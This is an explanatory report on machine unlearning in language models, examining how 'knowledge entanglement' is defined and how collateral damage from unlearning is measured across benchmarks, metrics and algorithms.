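# Defining Knowledge Entanglement in Language-Model Unlearning

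## What unlearning is and what entanglement is meant to explain

A large language model learns from training text and stores what it learns across billions of numerical parameters, with no separate entry for any one fact. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. This tends to make the model worse at other things too. Researchers often attribute that damage to "knowledge entanglement", the idea that unwanted and wanted knowledge are connected inside the model. They measure the connection in several ways that do not obviously agree, and sometimes they use "entanglement" to mean the damage itself.

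### Why anyone unlearns

Privacy was the first motivation for unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) recounts that since around 2016, technical experts and policymakers have looked to unlearning as a way to honour the "right to be forgotten" in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand that a company delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take it to cover models trained on the data as well, though this reading is still debated. Scrapping a whole model because one person out of many thousands objects would be disproportionate, so researchers looked for ways to remove that person's influence and leave the rest.

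Copyright is a second motive for unlearning. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning methods, cites the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. The legal pressure is real but uneven. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) mentions a fine of 15 million euros that Italy's data protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024 and that a court later overturned.

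Another target of unlearning is hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a chemical weapon or exploit a software flaw. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, regard removing it as much harder than unlearning for privacy. A deletion request under privacy law can specify particular records, whereas a dangerous capability may draw on many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless and some useful to doctors or security engineers.

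### Forget set, retain set, evaluation set

Suppose a developer has trained a model on an encyclopedia and now wants to remove the model's knowledge of biology but keep its knowledge of medicine and history. This example follows *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026), which sorted English Wikipedia into similar categories. Biology articles made up about 3.7% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words).

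The biology articles are the forget set. The retain set contains texts whose content the model should keep, and many algorithms train on it during unlearning to preserve that content. Here it would hold articles on history, geography and culture. An evaluation set is any body of knowledge used to compare the model before and after unlearning. Wybitul and colleagues placed medicine among the subjects closest to biology, which they used only for evaluation, so the unlearning objective included no term to preserve it. Medicine is an example of adjacent knowledge, and history is an example of distant knowledge. Performance lost on either is collateral damage.

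In the formal theory, "retain set" means all the training data outside the forget set, including medicine, but in practice it means whatever sample the algorithm is given.

The forget set can also be hard to define. Even with a fixed list of biology articles as a dataset, the subject of biology has no agreed boundary, and a page on antibiotics could fall on either side. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), which argues that the field overuses the word "unlearning", gives a smaller example in which a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France. Someone has to decide whether the model should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital. Until they do, a drop in related knowledge could count as damage or as success.

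### The retraining standard

The usual ideal avoids such judgements by pointing to a different model, the one that the developer would have had without the forget set. Let D be the training data, F the forget set and R = D \ F everything else. Let A be the training procedure. Training involves chance (random starting values, random order of texts), so A(R) is a distribution over possible models. Let U stand for the distribution over models that come out of unlearning. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, state the condition in a form inspired by differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much one person's data can influence a result. Unlearning is (ε, δ)-close to retraining if, for every measurable set B of models,

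Pr[U ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) ∈ B] + δ, and

Pr[A(R) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ B] + δ.

For any property a model might have, its probabilities after unlearning and after retraining may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. When ε = δ = 0, the two distributions over models are identical and the unlearning is exact.

Suppose, for example, that ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01, and 20% of models retrained without the biology articles can still name the parts of a cell because they learned them from medical pages. Then between roughly 17% and 23% of unlearned models should be able to do so. The unlearning procedure fails the standard if none of them can, just as it does if all of them can. Likewise, if leaving out biology would have made a freshly trained model somewhat worse at medicine, the unlearned model should be somewhat worse too.

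Almost nobody can check this condition for a language model. It concerns distributions, so a direct test needs many trained models of each kind. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) note in *TOFU* that the guidelines of a 2023 unlearning competition called for training and forgetting on more than 500 copies of a model, which is prohibitively expensive for a large model. Zhao and colleagues add that the values of ε and δ are unknown for most of the fast algorithms. Xu and colleagues observe that a fact may have reached the model through records that no one can identify. F is then unknown, so there is no definite D \ F to retrain on.

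Researchers settle for partial checks. Maini and colleagues trained a model on 200 invented authors, had it unlearn a few of them, and compared it with a reference model that had never been trained on those few. Because the authors are fictitious, the experimenters know exactly where the model's knowledge of them came from. The comparison uses a statistical test on one score. This is a far weaker requirement than closeness on every property, but the standard unlearning algorithms still did badly. Wybitul and colleagues, who used small models of 254 million parameters, decided when to stop unlearning by comparison with a model trained on Wikipedia without biology. They ended the run once the loss on biology exceeded that model's loss by a small margin.

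Yoon and colleagues point out that other well-known benchmarks have no retrained reference model. Much of the evidence on collateral damage therefore compares a model with its own earlier state, which measures how much the model changed but not how much it should have changed. Retraining also wouldn't satisfy everyone who asks for unlearning. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman, which might still produce something that looks like him.

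### Loss and perplexity

Most of the measurements rest on one quantity. At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average, over all T tokens, of the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | the tokens before it).

Perplexity is e raised to the loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, its loss is log 4 ≈ 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. If it gives them a probability of 1/20 after unlearning, its loss is about 3.00 and its perplexity is 20. Some papers would report this change as a fivefold increase in perplexity, and others as a rise of 1.61 in loss. The two are equivalent because log 5 ≈ 1.61.

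Neither number measures knowledge directly. A model can get worse at predicting the exact wording of a page on the French Revolution and still give the correct year the Revolution began.

### The algorithms

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the loss. Gradient ascent adjusts them to raise the loss on the forget set, which makes the biology articles less and less probable. The loss has no upper limit, and nothing in the procedure protects the model's knowledge of history or medicine. Barez and colleagues say that gradient ascent disrupts irrelevant knowledge along with the target.

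A common fix adds a second term to the training objective for the retain set. One version, gradient difference, minimizes the loss on the retain set while maximizing it on the forget set. Another penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions on retained texts have moved from those of the original model.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows the ascent. Let r be the probability that the model now gives a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The NPO loss for that answer is (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where β is a positive setting. At the start, r = 1 and NPO pushes the answer's log-probability down as strongly as gradient ascent does. As r falls towards zero, the push fades, which delays the collapse that gradient ascent can cause.

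Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's representations, which are the vectors of activations the model computes for an input at each layer. RMU trains the model so that biology texts produce representations pointing in a random direction at a chosen layer, while texts from the retain set keep their original representations.

### One word for the damage and for its cause

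All of these algorithms also affect text outside the forget set. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) ran gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, with forget sets drawn from Wikipedia passages on a single topic. On average, perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original value on the passages to be forgotten, 3.8 times on other passages about the same topic, and 2.4 times on passages about different topics. Entanglement is meant to explain the puzzling increase on different topics.

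The word "entanglement" is ambiguous. Maini and colleagues saw performance fall faster on knowledge closer to the forgotten authors and wrote that this "suggests the existence of *knowledge entanglement*", a conclusion they drew from behaviour alone. Wybitul and colleagues define entanglement as "the sharing of structure between knowledge domains in a neural network", which is a claim about the model's internals. Maini and colleagues also refer to internals in the same paper, where they chose one of their evaluation sets on the assumption that a model's weights are entangled with neighbouring concepts.

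These uses are incompatible. If entanglement means the loss of medicine when biology is removed, then "the model lost medicine because the two are entangled" only repeats the observation. If it means shared structure, the same sentence is a claim that could turn out to be false. A careful algorithm might remove one subject and keep the other even if they share a good deal of structure. A crude algorithm for removing biology might also damage the model's knowledge of history, without any special tie between the two subjects.

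In another use of the term, *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) describes a fact's entanglement as "how connected it is to the rest of the model's knowledge". The paper estimates this from how people, places and things occur together in the source texts, without damaging a model or examining its internals.

This range of uses suggests that the field has no agreed definition, though that is an inference and not a survey finding. The surveys do report related difficulties. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists "defining what knowledge should be erased or preserved" among the persistent challenges, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) finds fundamental problems in the definition of unlearning itself. Ren and colleagues write that knowledge is difficult to truly remove because models store it in an "entangled, non-linear way", but they use "entangled"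 as if its meaning were clear. Shah and colleagues perhaps come closest to acknowledging the gap when they write that research has begun to converge on the intuition "even without a unifying structural account" of why some knowledge is harder to remove.

### Four tests for a definition

A definition of entanglement can be perfectly clear and still be useless for a given purpose. Four questions help to sort the candidates.

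1. Which inputs does it need? The possible ones are the model, the data, the unlearning algorithm and the metric. Su and colleagues found that gradient ascent multiplied the perplexity of the forget set by almost 13 on one model, while two gentler algorithms never got beyond a factor of 1.65 on either of the models tested. A number obtained by running an algorithm belongs to that algorithm as much as to the model, and calling it a property of the model would be a mistake.

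2. Can anyone compute it before unlearning? A developer deciding whether to remove biology would like a warning about medicine in advance. Measures on the texts, or on the original model's representations, can provide one. A measured drop in performance comes too late for that run, although drops from earlier runs may help to predict it.

3. Do its values compare across models? It would be convenient to say that biology and medicine are twice as entangled in one model as in another. Wybitul and colleagues warn that the absolute values of their three measures are not comparable even from one pair of subjects to the next, and report only changes relative to a baseline model.

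4. Does it predict damage? The damage has to be something other than what went into the definition, or the prediction is empty. If entanglement means the medicine lost under gradient ascent, a fair test is whether it predicts the medicine lost under RMU. Even the direction of an effect may depend on the algorithm. Shah and colleagues found that well-connected facts from the forget set were more likely than isolated ones to survive one unlearning method, and less likely to survive another.

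## Defining entanglement by the damage done to other knowledge

The most direct candidate defines entanglement by how much unlearning one subject damages a model's knowledge of others. Biology and medicine, for example, are entangled to the degree that removing biology makes the model worse at medicine. Anyone who can test a model before and after unlearning can apply this definition without examining the model's internals.

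### TOFU's four test sets

An early version appears in TOFU, the 2024 benchmark built on 200 invented authors, which has an appendix titled "Knowledge Entanglement". Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each author, and trained existing language models on them for a few passes. The models then had to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Four sets of questions measured the result, at growing distance from the target:

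- the forget set, about the authors to be unlearned;
- the retain set, about the other invented authors;
- real authors, whom the model knew about already;
- world facts, which have nothing to do with authors in particular.

One of the scores is ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. Maini and colleagues tracked this score while Llama-2-7B unlearned ten authors by gradient difference. The score fell sharply on the retain set as it fell on the forget set. It fell less on real authors and hardly changed on world facts.

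They took this ordering as a sign of entanglement. They write that when researchers make a model forget one thing, "it also tends to forget other things unexpectedly". They compare this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. But they give no formula for entanglement and don't say how large a drop must be to count.

The ordering needs some caution because the description of a graded decline concerns only one of the 24 runs plotted in the appendix (two models, four algorithms, three sizes of forget set). In the runs where the curves for the four sets overlap, scores were extremely low and the model had begun to produce gibberish. A model in that state fails every test, so its scores can't show which subjects are related.

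The model may have lost the most knowledge about the retained authors partly because of how it learned about them. It learned about all the invented authors together, in the same short round of training and the same question-and-answer format, whereas it learned about real authors and world facts much earlier. This difference doesn't affect the comparison between real authors and world facts, where the model still lost more knowledge about real authors, the closer subject.

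*OpenUnlearning* (2025) notes that TOFU tests models on the same questions they trained on, which may inflate the scores. It revises the benchmark by adding paraphrased questions and newer models.

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports results for one of these newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, after it unlearned ten authors. Two of the methods tested train the model to reply that it doesn't know the answer, but they protect the retain set differently. Their forgetting scores were similar, at 61 and 65 out of 100. On model utility, which summarizes performance on everything else, one scored 73 and the other 0. TOFU defines utility as a harmonic mean, which falls to zero if any component does, so a score of 0 doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost all its other knowledge. Still, if entanglement is defined by the drop in utility, the same ten authors were far more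 entangled with the model's other knowledge under one method than under the other.

### Damage as a function of distance

TOFU has only three levels of distance from the target. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a continuous scale and supplies the formula that TOFU lacks, though it calls the spillover a "ripple effect" rather than entanglement.

Let U(θ, c) be the score of model θ on questions about a concept c, and let θ′ be the model after unlearning. The loss on that concept is

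Δ(c) = U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c).

For a target concept such as anthrax, the ripple effect at distance x is the average of Δ(c) over all concepts c at distance x from the target. Plotting this average loss in performance against distance gives a curve. The definition doesn't specify how to measure distance. It could be the number of links between two concepts in a database, or how similar two articles are as measured by a language model.

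Rinberg and colleagues extracted 584 topics from a standard set of test questions about biological weapons. For each topic, they retrieved up to about a thousand neighbouring Wikipedia articles and had a language model write multiple-choice questions about them, about 353,000 in total. They then tested Llama3-8B-Instruct before and after applying each of eight unlearning methods.

All eight unlearning methods made the model less accurate, most of all near the target. With one method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), accuracy recovered smoothly with distance from the target. With gradient difference, accuracy stayed well below the original model's at every distance. Earlier evaluations of the same methods had reported only minimal losses on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, so a broad test can evidently miss damage closer to the target.

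The distances are rough. The nearest article to the one on Agent Orange, the herbicide, was about an album of that name, and the seventh nearest was about the colour orange. Rinberg and colleagues asked paid workers to judge which of two articles was closer to a topic. The workers agreed with the computed ranking 85–97% of the time when one article was near and the other far, but no more often than chance when both were far. The left-hand part of the curve is therefore more reliable than small differences on the right.

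*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same decline within a single retain set. It measured how far each retained example lay from the forget set in the model's representations. The answers to closer examples changed more after unlearning.

### Three layers of damage

*PreUnlearn* provides the most detailed measurements of damage across domains. Su and colleagues took passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used a small separate model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that summarizes its meaning. A clustering algorithm then grouped passages with similar embeddings into ten clusters, which served as domains. They discarded the passages that didn't fit any cluster.

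They drew 100 forget sets from the ten domains, each with 50 passages. They unlearned each set separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with each of three algorithms, which produced 600 unlearned models. The algorithms were gradient ascent, NPO, and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own predictions after lowering the scores of the tokens to be forgotten. They kept each algorithm's settings fixed throughout, so differences between forget sets can't come from tuning.

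Su and colleagues measured perplexity on three layers: the forget set (L1), other text from the same domain (L2), and text from other domains (L3). In the Llama-3.1-8B results given earlier, gradient ascent raised perplexity by an average of 5.20-fold on L1, 3.80-fold on L2 and 2.42-fold on L3. The damage declines from layer to layer, as in TOFU, but here it also reached the distant knowledge.

These figures do not hold for the other algorithms. On the forget set, the ratio reached 12.85 for gradient ascent on Qwen2.5-7B but stayed between 1.05 and 1.65 for NPO and UNDIAL. An algorithm that barely changes the forget set will usually do little harm elsewhere. If entanglement were defined only as the rise in perplexity on other domains, any two subjects would look unconnected under a weak algorithm.

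The gap between Llama and Qwen also limits Rinberg and colleagues' conclusion that the ripple curve is a property of the unlearning method, not the model. They found nearly identical curves for ELM across four model families and for RMU across two. Su and colleagues tested neither method, so their results do not directly contradict this conclusion, but gradient ascent at fixed settings clearly had very different effects on two models of similar size.

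### The collateral damage ratio

A natural correction is to divide the damage elsewhere by the damage to the target. Write PPL for perplexity. The collateral damage ratio is

ρ = log(PPL after / PPL before, on the evaluation set) ÷ log(PPL after / PPL before, on the forget set).

Log-perplexity is the average loss, so ρ is the rise in loss on the evaluation set divided by the rise in loss on the forget set. Suppose unlearning biology raises the model's perplexity from 10 to 40 on biology and from 8 to 16 on medicine. Then ρ = log 2 / log 4 = 0.5, which means the loss on medicine rose half as much as the loss on biology.

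If ρ = 0, unlearning did not harm the model's performance on the evaluation set. If ρ = 1, it harmed performance there as much as on the forget set, so the unlearning was not selective. If ρ is above 1, performance fell more on the knowledge the model was supposed to keep than on the target. ρ is negative if the model gets better at the evaluation set, which might happen if the algorithm trains on similar text to protect it. For a very small training step, ρ reduces to a comparison of gradients, which links it to the model's internals.

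For Llama-3.1-8B under gradient ascent, the averages above give a ρ of about 0.81 for the same domain and 0.54 for other domains. ρ varied widely around such averages for individual pairs of forget set and evaluation set. The prediction errors that Su and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.14 for gradient ascent on Llama, and 0.11 to 0.20 across all combinations of model and algorithm. Some pairs of domains are therefore much riskier than others, even with the same algorithm and settings.

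Dividing by the damage to the target makes ρ very sensitive to small differences when the algorithm forgets very little. If perplexity rises by only 5% on the forget set, a 2% rise on the evaluation set gives a ρ of 0.41, and a 3% rise gives 0.61. Nobody using the model would notice that difference of one percentage point, yet it moves ρ by 0.2. A 5% rise is the low end of the range for NPO and UNDIAL. A value of ρ therefore means little unless the rise on the forget set is reported with it.

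The denominator also depends on how one tests the forgotten knowledge. Rinberg and colleagues found that accuracy dropped far more on the original weapons questions than on new questions about the same topics. They suspect that current methods suppress particular phrasings more than the underlying concepts. Su and colleagues measured L1 on the passages the algorithm had trained on. If perplexity behaves as accuracy did, it would rise less on new passages covering the same facts, and every ρ would be higher.

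ρ is also asymmetric. Removing biology might reduce the model's knowledge of medicine by half as much as its knowledge of biology, while removing medicine barely reduces its knowledge of biology. In ordinary speech, two entangled things are equally entangled with each other. Someone who adopts ρ as the definition has to give up that symmetry or average the two directions.

ρ is measured against the original model, so it also includes any loss that retraining without the forget set would have caused. The definition in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) counts only damage that retraining would have avoided.

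*Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses a similar comparison for a different purpose, which is to rank unlearning methods. A judge scores the model's answers, and the paper measures the fraction by which unlearning lowers the worst-case score on the forget set and the average score on the retain set. It ranks methods by a third measure, which combines these two into the share of the forgetting that occurred without a loss on the retain set. High damage relative to forgetting could be due to the algorithm or to the entanglement of the subjects, and this measure alone cannot distinguish between them.

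### Perplexity and accuracy disagree

The definition uses the term "performance", which can be measured in more than one way. Su and colleagues report both perplexity and accuracy for the same checkpoints (saved copies of the unlearned models), so the two measures can be compared directly. The first two rows below are their averages, and the last two are this report's calculations from those averages.

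| | Forget set (L1) | Same domain (L2) | Other domains (L3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, after ÷ before | 4.97 | 3.49 | 2.31 |
| Fall in accuracy, percentage points | 9.3 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| ρ from perplexity | 1 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Same ratio from accuracy | 1 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

For the same domain, ρ is log 3.49 / log 4.97 = 1.25 / 1.60, or about 0.78. The corresponding ratio for accuracy is 3.6 / 9.3, or about 0.39. Both are ratios of averages, which can differ from the average of the ratios from separate runs, so neither should be treated as a finding by Su and colleagues. Still, the gap is large. The damage to other knowledge in the same domain was more than three quarters of the damage to the target when measured by perplexity, but less than half when measured by accuracy.

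The same domain fared worse than other domains by both perplexity and accuracy. The damage to other domains was about two thirds of the damage to the same domain when measured by perplexity, and about four fifths when measured by accuracy.

Unlearning can raise the loss more on a question the model still gets right than on one it now gets wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.9 before unlearning and 0.5 afterward, with the rest spread over three wrong answers. The loss rises by 0.59, but the model still picks the right answer, so its accuracy is unchanged. On another question, the probability of the right answer falls from 0.4 to 0.3 while that of a wrong answer rises to 0.35. The loss rises by only 0.29, but the model now gets the question wrong. This happens because loss changes with any change in the probability of the right answer,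 while accuracy changes only when the right answer becomes or stops being the most probable one.

Another weakness of perplexity on running text is that most tokens in a passage carry no particular fact. *ReLearn* (2025) points out that averaging over tokens can hide poor output when some tokens have high probabilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses perplexity only to check that a model remains fluent, not to classify how well a method has unlearned. Su and colleagues concede that perplexity may rise without much effect on a model's performance, and that a model's answers may become less correct while its perplexity stays the same.

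Accuracy isn't a neutral standard either, because it depends on how hard the questions are and how plausible the wrong options look. Maini and colleagues found cases in which the wording of a model's answers deteriorated while the probability it gave to the correct answer held steady. They warned that the reverse can also happen, so they kept several metrics. Someone defining entanglement by damage would have to choose one metric or accept that two domains have a separate degree of entanglement for each metric.

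Averages over a whole evaluation set conceal something else, which is where the losses fall. An average drop of three points might mean that every topic got slightly worse or that a few vanished. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) therefore defines unintended loss one prompt at a time. A prompt exposes a "knowledge hole" if it meets four conditions:

- it is a valid, well-formed question;
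- the original model answers it well;
- the unlearned model answers it badly;
- the forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

The last condition excludes intended forgetting from the count. Some of the prompts are close to the forget set. To find more distant ones, the researchers train a prompt generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for prompts that the unlearned model answers badly. This works well for finding failures that a fixed test would miss. Because the search targets failures, it doesn't measure how common they are, so it cannot replace ρ as a measure of degree.

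### Forecasting the damage

A developer can measure the drop only after unlearning, so Su and colleagues asked whether ρ can be predicted from the texts alone, in time for a warning.

They described each forget set and each evaluation set by features such as passage length, range of vocabulary and how similar the passages are to one another. Other features compare the two sets, notably the distance between their centroids, or average embeddings. They then trained three kinds of statistical model to predict the damage from these features. Ridge regression takes a weighted sum of the features, while random forests and XGBoost combine many decision trees.

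The main test used 90 forget sets, and the predictor always forecast damage for a domain missing from its training data. A final test used the other ten forget sets, from a domain not used in any earlier round. The table gives R², the share of the variation in ρ that the predictions account for. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Each cell lists the results for ridge regression, random forest and XGBoost, in that order.

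| Model and algorithm | Main test (90 forget sets) | Held-out domain (10 forget sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent | 0.75 / 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.57 / 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | 0.55 / 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.54 / 0.58 / 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UNDIAL | 0.76 / 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.61 / 0.87 / 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gradient ascent | 0.79 / 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.50 / 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NPO | 0.34 / 0.53 / 0.49 | 0.39 / 0.51 / 0.69 |
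| Qwen2.5-7B, UNDIAL | 0.62 / 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.86 / 0.89 / 0.87 |

Much of the variation in ρ is therefore predictable from the texts before unlearning begins. ρ was easiest to predict for UNDIAL and hardest for NPO. The best predictor in each row had a root-mean-square error of 0.04 to 0.08 in the main test and 0.06 to 0.08 on the held-out domain.

The best figure in each cell somewhat overstates the method's practical performance, because a developer would not know in advance which predictor to trust. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the random forest had the best score in the main test, 0.87, but scored only 0.50 on the held-out domain, where ridge regression reached 0.75. A developer who always picked the winner of the main test would have scored between 0.50 and 0.87 on the new domain. Predictions at that level are still useful, but ten forget sets from one domain are limited evidence about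 new subjects in general.

Su and colleagues recommend using the forecasts to rank risks, not to predict exact perplexities. A rank correlation of 1 means the predictor puts all cases in the right order. In the main test, the best predictors reached 0.93 for gradient ascent, 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL, and at least 0.51 for NPO. A developer with several possible forget sets could use the ranking to decide which to test first or where to add retain text.

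The distance between the centroids of the forget set and the evaluation set mattered most, with greater distance predicting less damage. Its weight in the ridge regression was −0.077, with a z-score (the weight divided by its standard error) of −33, the largest in magnitude of any feature. Damage also tended to be greater when the forget set contained longer passages or many passages that closely resembled one another. Features of the evaluation set alone contributed less. The individual weights are hard to interpret because many of the features overlap. For instance, one measure of passage length in the forget set has a positive weight, while the spread in word counts has a negative one.

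Su and colleagues tested whether centroid distance alone could account for the forecast's accuracy, which would make the forecast merely a measure of topical similarity. On the instruction-tuned model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the other features to the centroid features raised the rank correlation from 0.43 to 0.54 for gradient ascent and from 0.35 to 0.56 for NPO, but barely changed it for UNDIAL (0.60 to 0.59). All six figures are well below the best results for gradient ascent and UNDIAL in the main test, so the strongest correlations may not carry over to instruction-tuned models.

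Su and colleagues also varied the mix of passages in the evaluation set without changing the trained predictors. The predicted damage rose steadily as the share of high-risk passages grew, but showed no such trend when they reshuffled the passages at random. The predictors were evidently responding to which passages were at risk, not to sampling noise.

Although the features come from the texts, each predictor was trained on ρ values measured in dozens of completed unlearning runs with the same model and algorithm. Su and colleagues did not test methods such as RMU that act directly on representations, and they warn that those methods may produce a different pattern of damage on the same texts. A developer who adopts a new algorithm would have to run it on a range of forget sets and measure the damage before being able to forecast it.

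## What a measured drop leaves undetermined

The damage that unlearning biology does to medicine is the outcome of an experiment, and that outcome depends on more than biology and medicine. Written out in full, the drop in performance is

drop = m(θ_ref, E) − m(A_s(θ₀, F, R), E).

Running algorithm A at strength s on the original model θ₀, with forget set F and retain set R, produces the model A_s(θ₀, F, R). E is the evaluation set, m is a metric on which higher scores are better, and θ_ref is the comparison model. The phrase "the entanglement of biology and medicine" mentions only F and E. Anyone who defines entanglement by the drop has to fix the other six inputs or show that they don't affect the drop.

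### The eight inputs

- The original model, θ₀. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught two small models the same invented facts and then tried to remove some of them. On Qwen3-0.6B, RMU brought accuracy on the forget set down to 15% while raising perplexity on ordinary sentences by 20%. On GPT-2 Small, accuracy was still at least 99% by the time perplexity had risen that far. The starting score matters as well. *Learning What to Forget* points out that a final forget-set score of 0.2 is excellent for a model that began at 0.9 but mediocre for one that began at 0.4.

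- The algorithm, A. In experiments by Wybitul and colleagues, RMU raised the loss on retained text by roughly a hundredth as much as weight divergence regularization (WDR), which trains on the retain set while pushing the parameters away from their original values. Even the order of the damage can change. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), which analyses a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reports that some methods hurt performance on the retain set more than on fresh test data, and others did the reverse.

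- The strength, s, which includes the number of training steps. Ko and colleagues give an example in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. Between steps 400 and 600 of one run, the share of harmful answers fell from 54% to 4%, while the quality of answers on neighbouring harmless topics barely moved (from 7.2 to 7.0 out of 10). By step 740 the harmful answers had gone completely, and the quality score had fallen to 3.4. Most of the damage came with the last few per cent of the forgetting.

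- The forget set, F, including its format. Xiong, Pepe and Chang, in *Designing Controllable Benchmarks for LLM Unlearning*, unlearned the same BBC News articles in several forms. Gradient ascent on the raw text cut performance by 48% on the target and 25% on retained material. With the articles reduced to short factual statements, the cuts were 44% and 16%.

- The retain set, R. Training on retained texts protects whatever resembles them, so a developer who adds medical articles to R may shrink the drop on medicine without changing anything about the original model.

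- The evaluation set, E. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) scored several methods on an earlier set of questions and on a more comprehensive one. On the more comprehensive set, every method left more of the target knowledge in place and did more damage to the rest.

- The metric, m. When Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, unlearned facts from the language model OLMo-7B, it became worse at writing answers to questions. Its scores on two tests that only compare the probabilities of given answers did not deteriorate.

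- The reference model, θ_ref. Most studies use the original model, and a few use a retrained one.

The measured drop also varies by chance. Ko and colleagues ran one algorithm with three random seeds. The original model scored 7.3 on neighbouring topics, and after unlearning the average score was 5.2 with a standard deviation of 2.1, so a single run could have shown severe damage or almost none.

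### Comparing at equal forgetting

The collateral damage ratio ρ adjusts for the strength of unlearning by dividing the damage by the forgetting. This works well if the two grow in proportion, but in the run just described they did not. The ratio would have been low at step 600 and much higher at step 740, even though the model, algorithm and texts were the same.

A retain–forget frontier avoids the assumption of proportionality. The experimenter runs an algorithm with several settings and records, during each run, how far the loss has risen on the forget set and on the retain set. For each rise in forget loss, the frontier gives the smallest rise in retain loss among the settings. If three settings each raise the forget loss by 0.4 and raise the retain loss by 0.10, 0.06 and 0.09, the frontier at 0.4 is 0.06. An evaluation set such as medicine can replace the retain set on the vertical axis.

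Wybitul and colleagues built such frontiers from four to six settings per method, with five random seeds for each, and measured every rise in loss from each model's starting value. They compared models at a forget-loss rise of 0.4, or about a 1.5-fold increase in perplexity. This holds the amount of forgetting constant and makes the result less dependent on one unlucky choice of settings.

The difference in retain cost between models still depends on the algorithm, though. The models were trained to differ in how separately they represented biology. Between the two extremes, the retain cost differed by a factor of about 4 under RMU and under a weighted form of gradient ascent, but by a factor of only 1.3 under WDR. If entanglement were defined as the height of the frontier, one model would be about four times as entangled as the other under the first two algorithms, but only 1.3 times as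 entangled under WDR.

Other researchers hold the damage constant and compare the forgetting. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) mixes the parameters of the original and unlearned models in whatever proportion brings performance on other text close to its original level, then measures how much of the forgetting remains. *GRU* (2025) applies the same procedure with retention targets of 85%, 90% and 95%. This is a fair way to rank algorithms, but because it fixes the damage in advance, it doesn't measure how much damage unlearning causes.

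Kaleem compared models only if their accuracy on the forget set was at most 15%, their accuracy on the retain set was at least 80% of the original model's, and their perplexity on ordinary sentences had risen by no more than 20%. Gradient difference never met all three conditions on either model. NPO met them on GPT-2 with two of three random seeds. A definition that relies on a matched point like this gives no value for an algorithm that doesn't meet the conditions.

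### The least possible damage

Since the trouble comes from the choice of algorithm, an obvious repair is to take the best one. Define the entanglement of F with E, at forgetting level t, as

D*(t) = the minimum drop on E over all algorithms, settings and retain sets that achieve forgetting of at least t.

Indiscriminate damage from a crude algorithm no longer counts as evidence of entanglement, because a better algorithm exists. This leaves only the damage that no algorithm could avoid, which is close to what people seem to mean when they call two subjects inseparable.

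No number of trials can establish D*. If the best of twenty algorithms lowers the medicine score by 5 points, then D* is at most 5, but a twenty-first algorithm might lower the score by only 1. More effort with an algorithm already tried can also lower the bound. In Kaleem's experiments on Qwen3, RMU failed to meet the three conditions within 600 training steps but barely met them when given 1,500, with the same model and facts.

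A lower bound requires a proof that covers every permitted algorithm. *SCOPE* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives one for image, face and speaker classifiers, which are much simpler than language models. The proof covers erasers that apply the same linear map to the classifier's internal features for every input. Under some assumptions about how the features are distributed, any such map that fully erases the differences between the forgotten classes must disturb the retained classes, unless the two groups rely on entirely separate directions in feature space.

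The same paper shows that the bound can be avoided with a gate, which applies the eraser only when the input looks like a member of a forgotten class and otherwise leaves the features alone. With ten speakers erased from a voice classifier, accuracy on the remaining speakers was 80.9% without the gate and 92.4% with it. In both cases, a newly trained classifier could recover none of the forgotten speakers from the features. Cai and colleagues prove that a gate that fires on exactly the right inputs does not harm performance on the retained classes.

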